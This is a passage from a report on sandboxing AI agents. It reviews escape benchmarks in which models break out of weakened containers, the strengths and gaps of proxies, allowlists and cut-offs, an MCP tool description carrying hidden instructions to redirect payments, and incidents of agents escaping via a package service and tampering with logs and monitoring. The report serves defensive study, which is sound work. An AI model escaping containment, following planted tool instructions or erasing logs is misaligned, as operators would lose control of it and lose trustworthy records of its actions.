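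To address this, Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs so that a security team can reconstruct what an agent did and keep a record for auditors. But Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Administrators retrieve the logs after the fact, so the team can use them to help explain a theft but not to interrupt it.

A company can recover some of the live view from the agent's network traffic and shared files. The traffic has to leave the computer, so a proxy on the company's network can log it as it passes. Changes to the shared folder also reach the host's disk, where security software can scan the files. The company still can't see activity that creates no network traffic and doesn't change the shared folder, such as an agent reading through a folder for passwords.

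### Who can cut the connection?

An alert about a permitted connection may arrive when data is already leaving, and the transfer continues until it is stopped. Sandboxes therefore need an automatic response for the clearest cases. Anthropic built a simple one into auto mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This catches an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but not one that makes a single harmful request that auto mode's classifier approves.

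The egress proxy or the host's firewall should have the power to cut the channel, because all the agent's traffic passes through them and the agent controls neither. NVIDIA argues that a control is not effective if the agent can decline to use it. An instruction telling the agent to stop when it notices something suspicious fails in the situation it is meant for.

The proxy can close the channel when, for example, a classifier flags the traffic, the agent reaches an upload limit or a person orders it. Only a person with authority over the policy should be able to reopen it, because a mistaken reopening can leak the user's files, while a mistaken disconnection usually just interrupts a task.

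Removing a domain from the allowlist may not cut off access to it. A proxy that checks a destination only when a connection starts leaves existing connections open, so the operator must close those too. A broader allowlist entry may also still permit the domain. Docker notes that the list of rules for a cloud sandbox doesn't show every rule that applies, and recommends attempting the connection and then checking the log. Its removal command deletes a matching entry from either the allow list or the deny list, so an operator could lift a ban by mistake. Adding a deny rule is safer than removing an entry.

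Operators can also cut an agent's access to a service by revoking its credentials. For example, Anthropic can revoke a Cowork virtual machine's session token without logging the user out. This works even if the agent has found another route to the network, but only for services that accept that token.

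## How well have these sandboxes held up in tests and in use?

The most direct evidence covers only the container around the agent, which is one part of an embassy-style sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a language model tries to get out of a container. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. SandboxEscapeBench has no domain allowlist or validator, so it doesn't test how well either works.

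### Eighteen weakened containers

In each task, the researchers give the model a command line, usually with administrator rights, inside a container with a known weakness. They tell the model that it has to escape, but not what the weakness is. To succeed, it must read a short text from a file on the machine that runs the container. That machine is virtual, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

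Four tasks involve orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. Eight involve the software that runs each container and its settings, and six involve the kernel. A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5, and two others independently gave similar ratings.

The first round tested nine models, with five attempts per task. The two best, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did equally well on the middle group:

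| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Time a professional would need | Success of the two best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Obvious or well-known configuration mistakes | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive privileges and known software flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex flaws that take research or several stages | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

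Marchand and colleagues don't give an exact figure for the easiest group, but their other figures imply that Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 30 of its easiest runs. It succeeded in 49% of its 90 runs, or 44. Fourteen of those successes were at level 3 and none were above it, which leaves 30. Containers with one of these configuration mistakes therefore didn't stop a good model from late 2025 in any of those 30 runs.

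Other models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18% of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Unwillingness may be part of the reason, since GPT-5.2 gave up before using its whole budget in 92% of its failed runs and often asked for proof that the test was authorised. An attacker might find a prompt that gets past such objections, so the highest escape rates are a safer guide to how strong a container needs to be.

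Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The success rate also rose with the number of tokens, by roughly the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. An operator who sees an agent fail a few attacks on a container has therefore learned little about what a more persistent agent could do.

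The trend averages over very different weaknesses. A model may fail a task at every small budget and then solve it with a larger one. Telling the model what the weakness was roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, but hardly helped GPT-5 once it had a reasonable budget.

### Later models with larger budgets

In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that no model had solved the kernel exploits or the advanced ways of gaining privileges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, has since solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, according to an update to the paper by Marchand and colleagues.

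They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, because 10 of 18 is 56% and its success rate over all runs was 49%. The improvement is large on either measure, but some of it may come from a bigger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, and the researchers didn't rerun the older models with that budget.

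Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of its 90 runs (about 84%), while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each escaped in about two thirds. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, and in 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures, the model failed because it crashed its own sandbox during an attempt and could no longer run commands.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That makes sense for a test of escape, but an operator may still lose work. In 18 of the 75 crashes across the newer models, the virtual machine around the container stopped responding. If the container ran directly on a laptop or server, such a crash could stop everything else running on that machine.

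The public tasks can no longer measure how much better the newest models are, because a model can't do better than solve all of them. The researchers keep a private set of tasks, but the update doesn't report results on it. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both came out after the update.

### How far the results apply to Agent Embassy

Every task contains a known weakness that the researchers chose to include, and nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it. The results therefore don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a patched and carefully configured container.

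Agent Embassy's tightly restricted container avoids many of the mistakes in the easier tasks. But it uses the host's kernel, so it depends on the operator to install security updates promptly and has no protection against unpublished kernel flaws, which the benchmark does not include.

Even experts leave gaps in such set-ups. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the tasks, models found four unintended ways out. The researchers discovered these by reading records of the successful runs and then tightened the configuration. Most operators know less about containers and read their agents' records less closely.

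Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that an ordinary Docker container is insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The benchmark excludes escapes from virtual machines, so it doesn't measure how much safer this is. The advice is still reasonable, because an agent that breaks out of the container then faces a second barrier of a different kind. An operator could run all three of Agent Embassy's containers inside one virtual machine. Giving the agent its own virtual machine would be better, because an escape from its container wouldn't reach the proxy and validator.

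### Designs that their makers tested

The designers of Sandlock, SideKernel and Airlock, described earlier, each evaluated their own system, as did Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) in *AgentBound*. Of the four evaluations, only *AgentBound* used a collection of working attacks.

AgentBound runs each MCP server in a Docker container. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and they otherwise often run directly on the host with the user's full access. A manifest file lists the kinds of access each server needs, and the user approves the specific folders and addresses.

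Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals an SSH key, then tested it while adding one restriction at a time. Without restrictions, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With file access limited as well, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the harm from eight, part of it from one and none of it from five. It blocked attacks in which a server contacted an address or touched a file outside its permissions, but not attacks that stayed within those permissions. For example, the description of a clock tool contained hidden instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The payment tool was allowed to make transfers, so the attack broke no file or network rule. The Cowork theft also used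 a permitted service to benefit the attacker.

These results may somewhat overstate AgentBound's protection. The researchers wrote the permissions for ten of the servers by hand during testing, and one of them approved the access. Someone who knows how a server will misbehave can choose tighter limits than a user who has just installed it. AgentBound downloads and installs each server before it applies the network limits, so a harmful installation script could run while the connection is still open. It also relies on Docker and the host's kernel, the layer that the models in SandboxEscapeBench broke.

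AgentBound can draft manifests with a language model, but wrong permissions in a manifest would weaken the protection. Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the drafts were correct, based on the opinions of the servers' developers. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 popular servers, and about three quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the 80.9% is 17 out of 21. This is the only outside judgement in any of the four evaluations, but it comes from a small group who may not be typical.

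The researchers also wrote their own manifests for 48 servers and compared them with the drafts. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions missing from the drafts. A missing permission usually gets noticed because it breaks a tool, but an unnecessary one can go unnoticed for years.

There is even less evidence about how the other three designs hold up against attacks. Wang and Zheng call their evaluation of Sandlock preliminary, and its security part consists of the ten checks described earlier. Abdollahi and colleagues argue from an analysis of Airlock's design that it is secure.

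Prasakis checked whether SideKernel and four similar products had 23 features that make a sandbox easier to use, such as pasting an image from the host. He did not test how well they resist attacks. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the features, and the other three had 12. SideKernel had eight of the nine file-sharing features and Docker had six, but Docker had all five network features and SideKernel had only three. Prasakis used yes-or-no tests to limit his own bias, but he took the features from the same list of users' complaints that he had used to decide what to build.

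A strong agent trying hard to escape the finished system would be a much tougher test than any of these. SandboxEscapeBench uses such agents, but in deliberately weakened containers without the proxy, allowlist or supervisor that the designs add.

### What the protection costs

The designers measured speed more thoroughly than security:

| Design | Measurement | Without the design | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
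| AgentBound | Starting one of five tool servers on Linux | 0.08–0.68 seconds | 0.39–0.96 seconds |
| Sandlock | Starting a small program | About 1 millisecond | About 6 milliseconds |
| Sandlock | Writes per second to Redis, a common database | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Sandlock | A short message and reply through its supervisor | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Airlock | An average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
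| Airlock | The local part of that task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |

AgentBound's startup delay hardly matters, because an agent usually starts a tool server once per session. After startup, AgentBound added an average of less than a millisecond to each file or network operation.

Start-up time matters more for Sandlock, which may have to start dozens of short commands a minute. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start in the same test, and it handled only about 76% as many Redis requests as an unprotected program. The Redis result is a best case for Sandlock because the test used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel mostly enforces by itself. Sending each message through the supervisor nearly tripled the time for a short exchange, but a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, thousands of times longer than the added delay.

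Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock on 12 tasks with the OpenClaw assistant, running each task six times with and without it. With Airlock, the local work took a third longer, but whole tasks took only 7% longer on average because the assistant spent most of its time waiting for the model. That average also depends a good deal on chance. Tasks that mostly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the model happened to take fewer steps. The researchers didn't check whether the assistant's answers were right.

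Airlock would have a larger effect on an agent that moves large amounts of data. The connection between Airlock's two virtual machines had a maximum speed 51% to 70% lower than a connection within one machine. Writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue lost about a third of their speed. Other file access slowed by at most 14%. All these figures come from the prototype board, and the designers expect a smaller slowdown on real hardware.

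For most agent work, then, speed is not a good reason to do without a sandbox, yet many people work without one. Of the 68 users of coding agents in Prasakis's survey, only 26 were using a sandbox and 35 had never tried one. Twenty-one of those 35 had never considered it, and nine thought the security wasn't worth the effort. The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security. If they are more careful than most users, the share of all users who have a sandbox may be even lower.

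### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox through a flaw in a package service they were allowed to use. In September, an agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot because its DNS lookups were not filtered well enough.

The July incident shows another risk of allowing a package service. The service is a program with its own flaws and often its own internet connection, so an agent that takes control of it gains whatever access the service has. The egress proxy may then receive only ordinary requests to a permitted domain.

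The first fix is to restrict which requests the agent can make to the service and which machines the service can connect to. An agent that installs packages needs to download them, but it doesn't need the service's administration pages or upload functions. The service needs to connect only to the registries it copies from. It shouldn't be able to connect to the operator's other machines, and it shouldn't hold credentials for them. A mirror that the operator fills in advance needs no outgoing connection while the agent is working.

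An operator reviewing an allowlist therefore has to check what each service can reach, as well as what it can do for the agent. If the package service can contact a build server and the build server can contact the internet, the agent may need to exploit only two flaws to get an open connection, even though neither machine's onward access appears on the agent's allowlist.

The second repair is to monitor the service's own traffic. A log of the agent's requests doesn't include connections that the service opens later. The operator needs a separate record of those, and an alert when one goes to an unexpected address. A package service contacts the same few registries every day, so an unusual connection should stand out.

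Operators should also treat every service an agent can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet. Companies often maintain internal services less strictly because they assume only staff can use them. An agent with a command line can send such a service any input, and can keep trying for hours. The service therefore needs prompt security updates, proper logins and as few functions as possible. This is a lot of work for a small team, which is another reason to keep the list of allowed services short.

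Finally, two independent layers should block forbidden traffic, so that one mistake doesn't let it through. For example, a proxy can refuse domains that aren't on the allowlist, while a firewall on another machine drops connections to every address except the ones the proxy needs. If a DNS filter wrongly answers a lookup, a firewall can still stop the agent from connecting to the address.

The layers have to be independent in practice. If both read the same allowlist, one bad entry opens both. If both run on the machine that hosts the agent, an agent that takes over that machine controls both. Testing each layer with the other switched off also helps, because a working layer can hide that the other has never blocked anything.

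In September, an alert came within 15 minutes, soon enough to be useful, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, which was too slow. In that time, even the slow leak in the earlier example, at one request a minute, could have sent out an encryption key. A connection to a destination that no policy permits is a clear enough signal to justify an automatic cut-off.

In November, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that follow-up audits had found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. An operator who relies on records inside the sandbox may therefore have no trustworthy records to investigate, so logs should be stored on a system the agent can't write to.

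Airlock can also store its records in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. When it does, it opens a new encrypted connection only after the ledger has stored the record, so even someone who later takes over Airlock's supervisor can't erase that connection from the history. Waiting for the ledger added about a quarter of a second per connection and raised the average task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. For agents that hold valuable credentials, that delay seems acceptable. The ledger records bad connections that the policy allows but doesn't stop them.

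### Thirty-seven days with Agent Embassy

Agent Embassy's own record is the 37-day run mentioned earlier. Nothing broke in the final 23 days, but the run had only one agent and one operator, and nobody was testing the boundary. No similar agent ran without a sandbox, so it is impossible to tell whether the sandbox prevented anything.

Twenty-three days is also a short time. A sandbox that failed at random once a month on average would still get through 23 days without a failure nearly half the time. The run shows that an agent could work within these limits for weeks, but it gives almost no information about what would happen if the agent, or someone directing it, tried to get out.
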